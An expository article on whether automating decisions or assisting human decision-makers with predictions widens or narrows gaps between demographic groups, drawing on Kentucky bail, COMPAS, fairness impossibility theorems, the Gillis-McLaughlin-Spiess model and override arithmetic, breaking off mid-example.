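# Automating decisions or assisting the people who make them: effects on disparities between groups

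## Automation, assistance and the ways to measure a gap between groups

Courts, lenders, hospitals and employers use predictive models in decisions about individual people, such as who is released before trial or who gets a loan. These uses are broadly of two kinds: automation, in which the model's output takes effect without a person deciding the case, and assistance, in which a person sees the output and then decides. The same model can leave different gaps between racial, gender or other demographic groups under the two arrangements, because people override the output in some cases, and those overrides may affect one group more than another.

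Bail illustrates the choice between automating a decision and assisting the person who makes it. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) recounts the case of Keith White, who faced charges in Fayette County, Kentucky, in August 2018 for possessing cocaine and marijuana, along with two traffic violations and a gun charge. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial.

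A decision is unaided when the judge makes it without a risk score. In Kentucky, this has usually happened during a phone call within 24 hours of booking, in which a court officer describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decides within a few minutes. Assistance adds a risk score to the same call. The checklist that Kentucky adopted in March 2011 had twelve questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, the lack of a verified local address added 2, and a prior felony conviction added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and the judge heard only the level. Automation would eliminate the call. Defendants with 13 points or fewer would go home and those with 14 or more would have to post money, regardless of what else an officer might have told the judge.

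### From no model to a binding rule

Between the judge alone and the binding rule lie two forms of assistance. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, orders the possibilities by how far the decision relies on the algorithm:

1. The decision-maker gets no algorithmic information.
2. The decision-maker gets a prediction.
3. The decision-maker gets a prediction and a recommendation.
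4. A rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome.

A recommendation attaches an action to a prediction of how likely something is, so somebody has to choose which levels of risk the action applies to. Kentucky's legislature made that choice in June 2011, when it recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, without changing how the scores were calculated. About 90% of cases fell into those two levels, but judges had been releasing defendants without money bail in only 32% of cases. A recommendation that matched the judges' existing practice would have covered scores below 4, while the legislature's covered scores below 14. Albright finds that the recommendation changed bail decisions beyond any effect of the risk levels, so a study that treats both as "the algorithm" combines the effects of a forecasting tool with those of a policy.

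Studies also differ in which arrangements they compare. Studies that find algorithms outperform judges usually compare unaided judges with a binding rule. Studies of tools that courts have adopted usually compare unaided judges with judges who are given a score, with or without a recommendation. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, points out that the result of one comparison doesn't determine the result of the other, because a tool may predict better than judges do and still fail to improve their decisions when they use it as advice.

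Many real systems combine more than one arrangement. Under partial automation, the model decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. Kentucky phased in such a programme between 2013 and 2017. As *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) describes the rules, court staff released a defendant without involving a judge if the arrest was an ordinary one, the charges were all on a list of mostly minor, non-violent misdemeanours, and the risk score was below 8 on a scale from 2 to 12. About 21% of cases met all three conditions. The arrangement continues as the Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol, and according to *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026), judges who receive the remaining cases see the risk scores and a recommendation. Kentucky therefore uses a binding rule for some defendants and assistance for everyone else. The binding rule can release people but cannot detain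 them, so any wrongful detention still results from a judge's decision.

Computer scientists usually divide cases between the model and a person according to the model's confidence. In selective classification or learning to defer, the model handles the cases it can predict with confidence and a person takes the uncertain ones. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, so a seemingly neutral rule can send one group's cases to human judgement far more often than another's.

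### What counts as a gap

Suppose that "flagging" a defendant means treating that person as high risk and imposing money bail. The selection-rate gap is the difference between groups in the share of defendants flagged, regardless of whether the flags were right.

An error-rate gap is a difference between groups in the false positive rate or the false negative rate. A false positive is a flag on someone who would not have offended or skipped court if released, and the false positive rate is the share of such people who are flagged. A false negative, or miss, is a failure to flag someone who would have done either, and the false negative rate is the share of those people who are not flagged. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) defines both errors by what the person would do if released, whatever the court decided, so the same definitions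 can be used for a judge alone, a judge with a score, and a score alone.

An outcome gap is a difference between groups in what happens to people after a decision. The bail decision alone does not determine who stays in jail, since some defendants pay bail and others remain in custody because another authority has a hold on them. If one group has less money, identical bail decisions will leave more of its members in jail. This can happen even when bail is not large. In Kentucky, money bail was typically hundreds of dollars, yet when automatic release replaced it, 47% of the affected defendants got out within a day who otherwise would not have.

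The same rule can produce a gap between groups on one of these measures and little or none on another. Suppose a court applies one rule to two groups of 100 defendants each. In group A, 40 people would offend if released, and the rule flags 30 of them along with 15 of the other 60. In group B, 20 would offend if released, and the rule flags 15 of them along with 8 of the other 80.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
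|---|---|---|---|
| Would offend if released (base rate) | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| Flagged (selection rate) | 45% | 23% | 22 |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| False positive rate | 25% | 10% | 15 |
| Flagged people who would offend | 67% | 65% | 2 |

The rule misses the same share of offenders in both groups, and flagged people are almost equally likely to be offenders in either group. But a harmless person in group A is two and a half times as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in group B.

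Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, offer a way to estimate how much of the 22-point gap in flags reflects a real difference in behaviour. They compare people from the two groups who would behave alike if released, then average the comparisons, weighting each by how common that behaviour is in the whole population. Here 70% of all defendants would not offend, and among them the gap in flags is 15 points. Among the 30% who would offend, the gap is zero. This average, the unwarranted disparity, is therefore 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 0, or 10.5 points. The other 11.5 points come from the larger number of would-be offenders in group A.

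Not everyone would call this kind of disparity "unwarranted". Nobody at a bail hearing knows who would offend. A decision-maker who predicts as well as the evidence allows and applies one risk threshold to everybody can still produce such a disparity, because harmless people in the higher-risk group more often resemble people who offend. Arnold and colleagues count this as discrimination, along with outright prejudice, but someone who thinks fairness means equal treatment at equal predicted risk would not.

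Removing group membership from the model's inputs does not remove the disparity either. Arnold and colleagues used New York City's bail records to test a group-blind model, which did not use race, ethnicity or gender as inputs. At the city's actual release rate of 73%, the model recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. A gap of 7.9 points remained between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

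### Why the measures conflict

When one group has a higher proportion of offenders, a rule that is more likely to flag offenders than harmless people can't have both equal error rates and equal selection rates. If its error rates are equal, it flags a larger share of the group with more offenders. If the rule instead misses the same share of offenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable but sometimes wrong, harmless people in the group with more offenders are more likely to be flagged. That group has proportionally more correct flags and therefore more mistaken ones, which fall on a smaller share of harmless people.

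Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the second point in an equation. Write *p* for the base rate, PPV for the share of flagged people who would offend, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In the example, the first term is 0.67 for group A and 0.25 for group B. The other two terms are almost the same for both groups, so the false positive rates differ by a similar proportion.

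Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Both were correct. Recorded reoffending was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, and with base rates that far apart, a score that passed the company's test could not also pass ProPublica's. However, validation studies often measure reoffending by new arrests, which, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, depend partly on policing resources. Some of the recorded difference in reoffending may therefore be a difference in who gets caught.

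Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores, without any cut-off. They asked for calibration (of the people given a 30% risk, 30% offend, in each group) and for equal average scores across groups, both among those who offend and among those who do not. These conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and can all hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) notes that any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates are unequal. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) finds no conflict between equal selection rates and equal error rates when base rates are equal.

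Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their theorem holds whether an algorithm or a system of human decision-makers produces the scores. Returning the decision to a judge therefore does not remove the conflict between measures, though it may change which measure is unequal and by how much.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Computing a selection-rate gap requires only a list of decisions, which is why *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves it out of its analysis. Error rates and unwarranted disparity are harder to measure because they depend on what people would do if released, and a court learns that only about the people it releases. This is called the selective labels problem. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting it in a microlending company's records. When a loan officer had approved an application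 that the model would have refused, repayment data showed which of them was right. There was no repayment data when the officer had refused an application that the model would have approved, because no loan was made.

The missing cases are not a random sample. In bail, they include every false positive, the error at the centre of the COMPAS dispute. It is also unsafe to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, since the judge may have detained them for reasons not recorded in any database.

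Researchers have two main ways around this. One uses courts that assign cases to judges roughly at random. If a judge released nearly everyone, researchers could observe each group's base rate from that judge's cases. Where no judge is that lenient, they extrapolate from the most lenient ones. Arnold and colleagues did this with 268 New York judges. Looking only at released defendants would have lowered their estimate of the unwarranted disparity by 1.2 points, a modest distortion that could be larger elsewhere.

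The other way is to randomise assistance itself. Suppose that, out of every hundred defendants, judges who see a score release five fewer who then stay out of trouble than judges who do not. Random assignment gives both groups of judges about the same share of harmless defendants, so the judges who see the score must have detained about five more of them per hundred cases. This lets researchers measure the difference in false positives, though not the total. They have no such count for a model that has never decided a real case, so they can only put bounds on its errors. Evidence comparing assisted with unaided decisions is therefore usually firmer than evidence on automation.

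### Fairer by what measure, at what rate, compared with what

Whether assistance is fairer than automation depends on the measure, since the rule in the example is fair by its miss rates but unfair by its false positive rates. The overall decision rate matters just as much. If a judge ignores half of the example's flags at random, the selection-rate gap falls from 22 points to 11 and the false positive gap from 15 to 7.5, but the judge has shown no insight and now misses 62.5% of offenders in each group. A court that releases everybody has no gap in bail decisions. Albright observes that a score ranks defendants but doesn't determine how many of them should face money bail. The overall rate will often differ between a judge's decisions and a model's, and that alone will account for part of any difference in their gaps. Arnold and colleagues dealt with this by setting their model's release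 rate equal to that of the city's judges, then checking other rates. The disparity persisted until the model was releasing almost everyone.

A claim that assistance narrows or widens a gap also needs to state what assistance is being compared with. Suppose that, at the same release rate, the unwarranted disparity is 12 points when judges decide unaided, 9 when they see a score, and 6 when the score alone decides. A court that gives its unaided judges the score as advice narrows its gap by a quarter. If a court already lets the score decide and brings judges back in to make the process fairer, its gap widens by half.

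## A model of a biased decision-maker who learns from a prediction

People who see a prediction usually have some belief about the case already, and their decisions combine the two. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023) model this mathematically for a person who exaggerates the difference between two groups. Their main result is that removing group membership from a prediction's inputs, a common safeguard, closes the gap between otherwise similar people when the decision is automated, but can leave the person's bias untouched when the prediction only assists them. In that case, the gap is larger than it would have been with a prediction that took group membership into account.

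### The set-up

The decision-maker in the model gives a numerical assessment, such as an estimate of someone's test score, rather than a yes or no. For example, two groups of test-takers might be alike in everything on record, such as age and education, but members of group 1 score 52 on average and members of group 0 score 48, so the true difference, *D*, is 4 points. Within each group, scores have a variance, *s*², of 100, or a standard deviation of 10 points.

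An evaluator tries to estimate each person's score as accurately as possible, with a penalty that grows with the square of the error. The evaluator believes that the average score is 55 for group 1 and 45 for group 0, so the believed difference, *d*, is 10. The evaluator's uncertainty about each average has a variance, *t*², of 4, so an error of 2 points in either would not be very surprising.

The prediction is an average of past scores from *n* training cases, half of them from each group. A group-blind prediction pools all the cases and gives everybody the same number, close to 50. A group-aware prediction averages each group separately and will be close to 52 for one group and 48 for the other. The evaluator sees only the prediction for the person being evaluated, not the training cases.

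The gap here is the difference between the estimates for two people who differ only in their group. A group-blind rule therefore always has a gap of zero, even if it selects people from different groups at different rates, as Arnold and colleagues' bail model does.

### Five ways to decide

Group-blind automation gives everyone about 50, for a gap of 0. Group-aware automation gives one group 52 and the other 48, for a gap of 4. The unaided evaluator gives them 55 and 45, for a gap of 10.

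Now suppose the evaluator sees the group-blind prediction of 50. This doesn't correct the mistake, because 55 and 45 average to 50, and so do 52 and 48. An evaluator who had believed the averages were 60 and 50 would learn that these beliefs were too high overall and, with 50 training cases, would lower them to 57.5 and 47.5. The estimates would improve, but the gap would still be 10, because a pooled average gives information about the general level of scores but not about the difference between the groups.

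A group-aware prediction does carry that information, and the evaluator weighs it against the prior belief according to how uncertain each one is. With 50 training cases, each group's average rests on 25 scores and has a variance of 100/25, or 4. The evaluator's own doubt also has a variance of 4, so the evaluator goes halfway, from 55 to 53.5 and from 45 to 46.5. The expected gap is 7. In general it is

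[*s*²·*d* + (*n*/2)·*t*²·*D*] / [*s*² + (*n*/2)·*t*²]

With 50 cases, the gap is (1,000 + 400) / (100 + 100), or 7. With 450 cases, the group averages are much more precise, so the evaluator moves nine-tenths of the way towards them. The gap becomes (1,000 + 3,600) / (100 + 900), or 4.6.

| | Expected gap | *d* = 10, *n* = 50 | *d* = 10, *n* = 450 | *d* = 1, *n* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind automation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
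| Group-aware automation | *D* | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unaided decision | *d* | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Assistance, group-blind prediction | *d* | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Assistance, group-aware prediction | weighted average of *d* and *D* | 7 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

This result depends on the two groups having equal numbers of training cases. If 45 of the 50 cases came from group 1 and 5 from group 0, the evaluator's beliefs would move about 64% of the way to the data for group 1 but only 17% for group 0. Most of the mistaken belief about group 0 would remain, and the gap would be about 7.6.

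### Between the belief and the data

The formula is a weighted average, so the expected gap under group-aware assistance always lies between the gap the evaluator believes exists and the gap in the data. When evaluators exaggerate the difference, as in the example, showing them a group-aware prediction narrows the gap from 10, when they decide unaided, to 7. But if the same prediction had been making the decisions alone, letting evaluators make them with its help widens the gap from 4 to 7.

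Both effects change direction when the evaluator underestimates the difference. In the last column of the table, the evaluator believes the group averages are 50.5 and 49.5, so *d* is 1. A group-aware prediction moves the evaluator's estimates to 51.25 and 48.75, a gap of 2.5. This is smaller than the gap under group-aware automation, but larger than the gap of 1 without the prediction. Accurate information therefore leads this evaluator to treat similar people from the two groups more differently.

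Someone who wants estimates to match the data will welcome that change, but someone who wants similar people to be treated similarly won't. Gillis and colleagues point out that this second aim can be reasonable even when the difference in the data is real. That difference may come from unrecorded characteristics or reflect past discrimination.

The belief and the data can also point in opposite directions. If the evaluator thinks group 1 scores 4 points lower, when in fact it scores 4 points higher, moving halfway from the belief to the data produces a gap of zero. The final estimates don't distinguish between the groups, even though the evaluator's belief was wrong and the prediction did distinguish between them.

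### What removing group membership does

The contrast between automation and assistance is clearer when the gap and the error are shown together. The errors below are expected squared errors, excluding the unavoidable scatter of individual scores, for *d* = 10, *D* = 4 and 50 training cases.

| | Gap, group-blind | Gap, group-aware | Error, group-blind | Error, group-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
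| Automation | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Assistance | 10 | 7 | 9.5 | 3.25 |

Group-blind automation is 2 points off for each group, which adds 4 to the error, and chance variation in the training cases adds another 2, for a total of 6. Group-aware automation has no systematic error, but each average uses half as many cases, so chance variation adds 4, which is the whole error. An organisation that automates therefore has to choose between a smaller gap and a smaller error.

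When the prediction assists the evaluator, including group membership reduces both the gap and the error. The evaluator remains 3 points off for each group with a group-blind prediction, but only 1.5 with a group-aware one. The group-blind prediction even raises the error slightly above the unaided evaluator's 9, because this evaluator was already right about the overall average and the prediction added only noise. For the evaluator who believed in averages of 60 and 50, the same group-blind prediction would cut the error from 34 to 15.75 without changing the gap, so an improvement in accuracy is not evidence that a tool has reduced disparity.

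Although it is biased, the group-aware evaluator is also more accurate than the group-aware prediction alone, with an error of 3.25 against 4. The prediction relies on averages of 25 scores, which are imprecise, and the evaluator's knowledge of the general level reduces that imprecision. With 450 cases this advantage disappears.

Gillis and colleagues prove two theorems that extend these results to groups of unequal size and beliefs of other shapes. Their disparity reversal theorem applies when the true difference is zero or more and the evaluator overestimates it. Given enough training cases in each group, a group-aware prediction will almost certainly bring the gap below the believed difference, while a group-blind prediction leaves it at least that large. Under automation, the group-aware rule produces the larger gap because the group-blind rule produces none.

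The trade-off reversal theorem also covers accuracy, and it applies when the true difference between groups is above zero. With enough data, including group membership makes decisions more accurate under both automation and assistance. It also widens the gap between groups under automation but narrows it under assistance.

Without enough data, group-blind automation can be both more accurate and more equal than group-aware automation. If the true difference were 2 points instead of 4, the group-blind version based on 50 cases would have an error of 3, against 4 for the group-aware version. Pooling the cases removes more error from chance variation than ignoring such a small difference adds. With 50 cases, this holds for any true difference below about 2.8 points. Under assistance, a group-aware prediction can also reduce accuracy if the evaluator is already nearly right. With *d* = 5 and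 *D* = 4, it narrows the gap from 5 to 4.5 but raises the error from 0.75 to 1.06.

The theorems also rest on four assumptions about the evaluator and the measure:

- The evaluator cares only about accuracy.
- The evaluator updates as a Bayesian, which means giving each piece of information the weight that its precision deserves.
- Data can change the evaluator's mind. The theorems may fail for someone who has ruled the truth out in advance.
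- The gap compares people with equal recorded characteristics.

The example also assumes that the evaluator is equally unsure about both groups, so a pooled average moves both estimates by the same amount. An evaluator who felt certain about group 1 and unsure about group 0 would respond to an unexpectedly high pooled average by raising only the estimate for group 0, and the gap would shrink even though the prediction was group-blind. The theorems exclude such cases by assuming that the evaluator believes the groups differ by at least *d* whatever the pooled average is.

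Even under automation, whether removing group membership helps depends on how disparity is measured. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, study the difference between groups in how often a rule is wrong, or how serious its mistakes are. A medical reading might indicate illness when high in one group and when low in the other. A rule that uses the reading without group membership cannot then be accurate for both groups. Liang and colleagues call inputs group-balanced if the best rule for each group makes fewer errors in that group than in the other. They consider a regulator who controls the inputs while somebody else, who cares only about accuracy, chooses the rule. With group-balanced inputs, excluding group membership is worse for every regulator who wants fewer errors and a smaller difference in errors, however the regulator weighs the two aims.

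This result doesn't hold for all inputs. For instance, hospital records may be more accurate for high-income patients than for low-income patients, so that even the rule that is best for low-income patients makes more errors for them than for high-income patients. In that case, at least some regulators lose nothing by excluding group membership.

Removing group membership from a rule's inputs also changes how many people it selects from each group. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) tested a hiring algorithm that adds a bonus to an applicant's predicted quality when the data contain few similar people. Removing race, ethnicity and gender from its inputs increased the number of Asian applicants selected relative to white applicants. When the algorithm used race, it gave Asian applicants smaller bonuses because the data contained so many of them, and it gave them less credit than others for having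 attended a top school.

### An experiment with maths scores

Gillis and colleagues tested their ideas on 1,241 participants recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. The participants made 14,248 guesses about how well 207 men and 189 women had done on a maths test of six questions in an earlier study. Each participant saw up to twelve profiles. A profile gave one test-taker's age, gender and education, and an average score from other test-takers, which served as the algorithmic prediction.

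The experiment had six conditions, which differed in whose scores went into that average:

| What the average matched, apart from gender | Group-blind version | Group-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All test-takers | Same gender |
| Age | Same age range | Same age range and gender |
| Age and education | Same age range and education | Same age range, education and gender |

Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) preregistered a plan to assign 375 participants to each of the two conditions in the middle row and 125 to each of the others. Participants' pay depended on the square of their error, so their best strategy was to state their best guess. This makes them much like the theory's accuracy-seeking evaluator. Everyone also learned the overall average score, so the experiment compares two kinds of assistance and has no completely unaided group.

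Women had done better than men on average, but participants who saw group-blind averages guessed, on average, that men had done better. The difference shrank as the averages took account of age and education, but it stayed in men's favour. When participants saw group-aware averages, the difference between their guesses for women and men was indistinguishable from zero in all three conditions. The predictions themselves had no gap between the genders in the blind versions and a gap in women's favour in the aware ones.

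In these results, each profile is weighted by how common its combination of age, education and gender was among the real test-takers. The researchers did this because they had chosen profiles in which women and men were equally educated and of similar ages, whereas fewer women than men in the earlier study had a four-year college degree.

The result changes without the weights, when the comparison is between women and men of similar age and education. Participants with group-blind averages rated women and men about equally, while those with group-aware averages rated women higher. The group-aware averages therefore widened the gap between guesses for women and men, but also brought it closer to the true difference, which arose largely because educated women, especially older ones, outscored educated men.

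Both results can be true if participants gave women and men the same credit for a degree. Suppose they guessed 60% for graduates and 50% for everyone else, and that 40% of women and 60% of men were graduates. The average guess would be 54% for women and 56% for men, even though women and men with the same education received the same guess. Gillis and colleagues therefore call the picture nuanced, and attribute the weighted gap to a misunderstanding of how education and performance are related among women and men rather than to outright bias against women with similar profiles.

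The unweighted comparison is the one that matches the gap in the theory, because it holds age and education equal. In it, participants resembled the evaluator with *d* = 1, who underestimates a real difference and widens the gap after seeing group-aware data. The experiment supports the idea that people move towards such data. It offers less support for the theorems' central case, in which people exaggerate a difference between otherwise similar people, because the participants did not exaggerate one. The researchers describe the results as preliminary and say that explaining them fully would require a theory that also covers groups with different characteristics.

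### Dislike and stubborn beliefs

An evaluator might correctly believe that the groups differ by 4 points but widen the gap by another 6 out of dislike for group 0. Without a prediction, this evaluator produces a gap of 10, the same as the evaluator with the mistaken belief. A group-aware prediction matches what this evaluator already believes, so the gap stays at 10. Automating the decision would remove the effect of the dislike, but giving the evaluator either kind of prediction as advice would not.

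Researchers can't tell these two people apart using only records of past decisions. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) show in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that many combinations of dislike and mistaken belief produce the same discrimination. They also show that comparing decisions with true outcomes doesn't identify the combination unless researchers know what the decision-makers believed. In their review of economics papers on discrimination from 1990 to 2018, fewer than 7% accounted for inaccurate beliefs in the analysis.

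Their own experiment separated the two by supplying information. They asked 577 online participants to act as employers and offer wages to workers who had answered 50 maths questions. An employer earned a cent for each question a hired worker had answered correctly. Employers offered Indian workers 2.14 cents more than American workers, although the Americans had answered slightly more questions correctly. They offered men 1.05 cents more than women, but the men had answered 3.32 more questions correctly.

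After twenty offers, the employers learned the true average for each group and then made ten more. The premium for Indian workers fell by half. The gap between men and women grew by 0.64 cents, or by one cent after adjusting for the workers' other traits and for differences between employers. Accurate information thus moved both gaps toward the true differences between groups, as the model of Gillis and colleagues would predict. Employers acting on dislike alone would have had no reason to change their offers. Bohren and colleagues caution that information could also backfire outside the laboratory, because an employer who learns that a difference is smaller than expected may still start paying more attention to it.

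A mistaken belief can also be hard to change. Lowering *t*² from 4 to 1 makes the evaluator more confident and raises the assisted gap with 50 training cases from 7 to 8.8. At *t*² = 0, the gap is 10 however much data the prediction uses. Rackstraw (2022), in *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market*, found that employers' responses to accurate information about the productivity of Black and white workers depended on their implicit biases. If the most biased people are the least willing to learn, group-aware assistance will reduce disparities least in their decisions, where the model suggests it should reduce them most.

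People may also combine information badly without any such motive. Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2022) found in an experiment that participants gave too much weight to their own subjective judgements while also applying crude biases about groups. They conclude that using the same information better could considerably reduce discrimination without reducing accuracy. Gillis and her co-authors have since extended their own work to cover some of this behaviour. The Max Planck Institute's *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2025), an abstract for a talk by Gillis, describes a version that models preferences and updating as well as beliefs. The main conclusion remains that excluding group information may fail to reduce disparities and can increase them.

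### Biased records and private information

So far, the model has assumed that the training data reflect the difference between the groups accurately. If the data exaggerate the difference, a group-aware prediction will too. Suppose the true difference is 4, biased records put it at 12, and the evaluator believes it is 10. The group-aware prediction raises the assisted gap to 11 with 50 training cases and to 11.8 with 450. The gap grows with more data because the evaluator has more reason to trust the prediction. Removing group membership would leave the gap at 10, so here it would be the better choice under assistance as well.

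Police records of drivers' speeds are a real example of such records. Bohren and colleagues cite research showing that officers are more likely to write down a reduced speed for a white driver than for a minority driver, so anyone who learned about speeding from those records would get a false impression of the difference between the groups. Gillis and colleagues list biased data among the considerations outside their model that could be reasons not to include group membership. Legal limits may rule out using group membership in any case.

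The evaluator in the model also knows nothing about an individual beyond what is on record. Real decision-makers often know more. A loan officer may have visited the applicant's shop, and a doctor can see how ill a patient looks. This private information is a common argument for assistance, but its value depends on people recognising when they have it. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesises that people tend not to recognise this, and give an algorithm the same weight in every case, whether or not they know something useful that it lacks. Such a person would override the prediction too little in some cases and too much in others, and the overrides could affect the two groups unevenly.

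Private information can also overlap with a group-aware prediction. Suppose the whole 4-point difference exists because fewer members of group 0 have taken a certain maths course, which is not on record but comes up in an interview. An evaluator who lowers the estimate for people without the course has already accounted for the difference. Lowering it again because the prediction for group 0 is lower counts the same disadvantage twice. Among people who missed the course, the evaluator would then give a lower estimate to a member of group 0 than to an otherwise identical member of group 1, although the two would be expected to score the same. Research by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists similarly fail to allow for the overlap between an AI prediction and what they can see for themselves.

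## How overrides and partial automation change each group's error rate

In the model of Gillis and colleagues, the evaluator gives a number, which a prediction can move by a little or a lot. But many real decisions are yes or no, so a person who sees the prediction either follows it or overrides it, and each override either corrects a mistake or creates one.

### Counting corrections and new mistakes

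Let *a* be the model's error rate in a group, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that the person wrongly overrides. The group's error rate under assistance is

*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

The first term counts the model's errors that the person leaves uncorrected, and the second counts the errors the person introduces by overriding correct model decisions. Because the formula only tallies errors, it holds for any yes-or-no decision, whatever the person's reasons.

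Suppose the model is wrong about 20% of people in group A and 30% in group B. Automation leaves a gap of 10 points.

| | *a* | *c* | *w* | Error under assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| Group B, poor review | 30% | 30% | 15% | 31.5% |
| Group B, good review | 30% | 70% | 5% | 12.5% |

Out of 100 decisions about group A, the person corrects 10 of the model's 20 mistakes but makes 4 of its 80 correct outputs wrong. With poor review of 100 decisions about group B, the person corrects 9 mistakes but adds 10.5 new ones, and the gap in error rates grows from 10 percentage points to 17.5. With good review, group B's error rate ends up 1.5 points lower than group A's.

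Assistance is more accurate than automation for a group when *w*/*c* is below *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's error rate for that group, *c* is the share of the model's errors that the person corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct decisions that the person wrongly overrides. That limit is 0.25 for group A and 0.43 for group B, so a person can make more mistaken overrides where the model is worse and still improve on it. Poor review has a ratio of 0.5, which is above both limits, so group B would have been better off with automation even though the person corrected almost a third of the model's errors.

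If *c* and *w* are the same for both groups, assistance multiplies the model's gap by (1 − *c* − *w*). Giving group B the same review as group A would bring its error rate to 18.5% and the gap to 4.5 points. But reversing one output in five at random would also narrow the gap, to 6 points, while raising the error rates to 32% and 38%.

The formula also works for false positives alone, with *a* as the share of harmless people the model flags, *c* as the share of those flags the reviewer lifts, and *w* as the share of harmless people the reviewer flags when the model did not. Suppose the model wrongly flags 20% of harmless people in both groups. With the values of *c* and *w* for group A and for poor review of group B, the false positive rates become 14% and 26%. The overrides therefore create a 12-point gap between groups that had equal rates under the model alone.

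### What moves the two rates

Private information can raise *c*, but it may not be equally good for every group. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) consider side information that makes a decision-maker accurate about one group but confuses them about another.

A judge who stereotypes a group as more dangerous than it is will remove too few of the model's mistaken flags and add too many of their own, but will also catch some offenders the model missed. Suppose the model misses 10 of a group's 40 would-be offenders and flags 15 of its 60 harmless members. The judge then flags ten more people, six of them would-be offenders and four harmless. The group's overall error rate improves, because total errors fall from 25 to 23, but its false positive rate rises from 25% to 32%.

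Deference lowers both *c* and *w*, which brings the results closer to those of automation. If it halves both rates in the first example, the gap with poor review of group B falls from 17.5 points to 13.75, and the gap with good review changes from 1.5 points in group B's favour to 4.25 points against it. Deference therefore prevents good overrides as well as bad ones. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites research in which people often followed incorrect recommendations, and in which explanations made them more likely to accept an output whether or not it was right. Reviewers can also defer selectively. Someone who questions high risk scores for group A but accepts them for group B will correct fewer false positives in group B, even if they never make a score harsher.

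### When a recommendation changes who is blamed

People may also follow a recommendation that they believe is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who suffers an extra personal loss when they go against a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. A judge who releases someone despite a recommendation to detain can expect more criticism if that person offends. A doctor who skips a recommended test may fear a malpractice suit.

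Let *f* be the weight a judge gives to detaining a harmless person, *m* the weight of releasing someone who then offends, and *b* the extra weight of being blamed for such a release when the recommendation was to detain. Without this blame, the judge releases anyone whose chance of offending is no higher than *f*/(*f* + *m*). After a recommendation to detain, the cut-off is *f*/(*f* + *m* + *b*). If all three weights are equal, the cut-off falls from 50% to 33%. A judge who puts the risk at 40% after meeting the defendant and reading the recommendation will then detain someone they would have released without the extra blame.

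The opposite mistake, detaining someone needlessly, seldom brings blame because nobody sees what the person would have done if released. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that greater blame of this kind never improves decisions when they are judged by *f* and *m* alone, and that in some settings giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none.

Their model has no demographic groups, but fear of blame can widen the gap in error rates between groups even if the judge treats every group alike. Suppose an algorithm recommends detention for 25% of harmless people in one group and 10% in another, and the judge detains no other harmless people. If the judge overrides 60% of these mistaken recommendations, the false positive rates are 10% and 4%. If fear of blame lowers the override rate to 20%, the false positive rates rise to 20% and 8%, and the gap grows from 6 to 12 percentage points.

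McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm recommend detention less often than it would if it made the decisions itself, or give no recommendation in borderline cases. They prove that if judges face no blame for the absence of a recommendation, some policy that includes this option does at least as well as both the judge alone and the algorithm alone.

However, *Unequal Uncertainty* points out that if a lender's system withholds uncertain predictions, applicants from groups with sparse credit histories will more often face a longer wait and depend on which loan officer they get. The article favors showing the prediction with a yellow warning flag, though it says it is unclear whether this improves decisions, partly because people struggle to interpret uncertainty. People could also still fear blame for going against a flagged recommendation to detain.

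### Combining a person and a model

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, start from the unaided person's error rather than from overrides. They divide cases into types, which may correspond to demographic groups, and assume that the error with assistance for each type lies between the unaided person's error and the algorithm's. The person may rely more on the algorithm for some types than for others.

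In one example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The figures are average errors, and the two types of patient are equally common.

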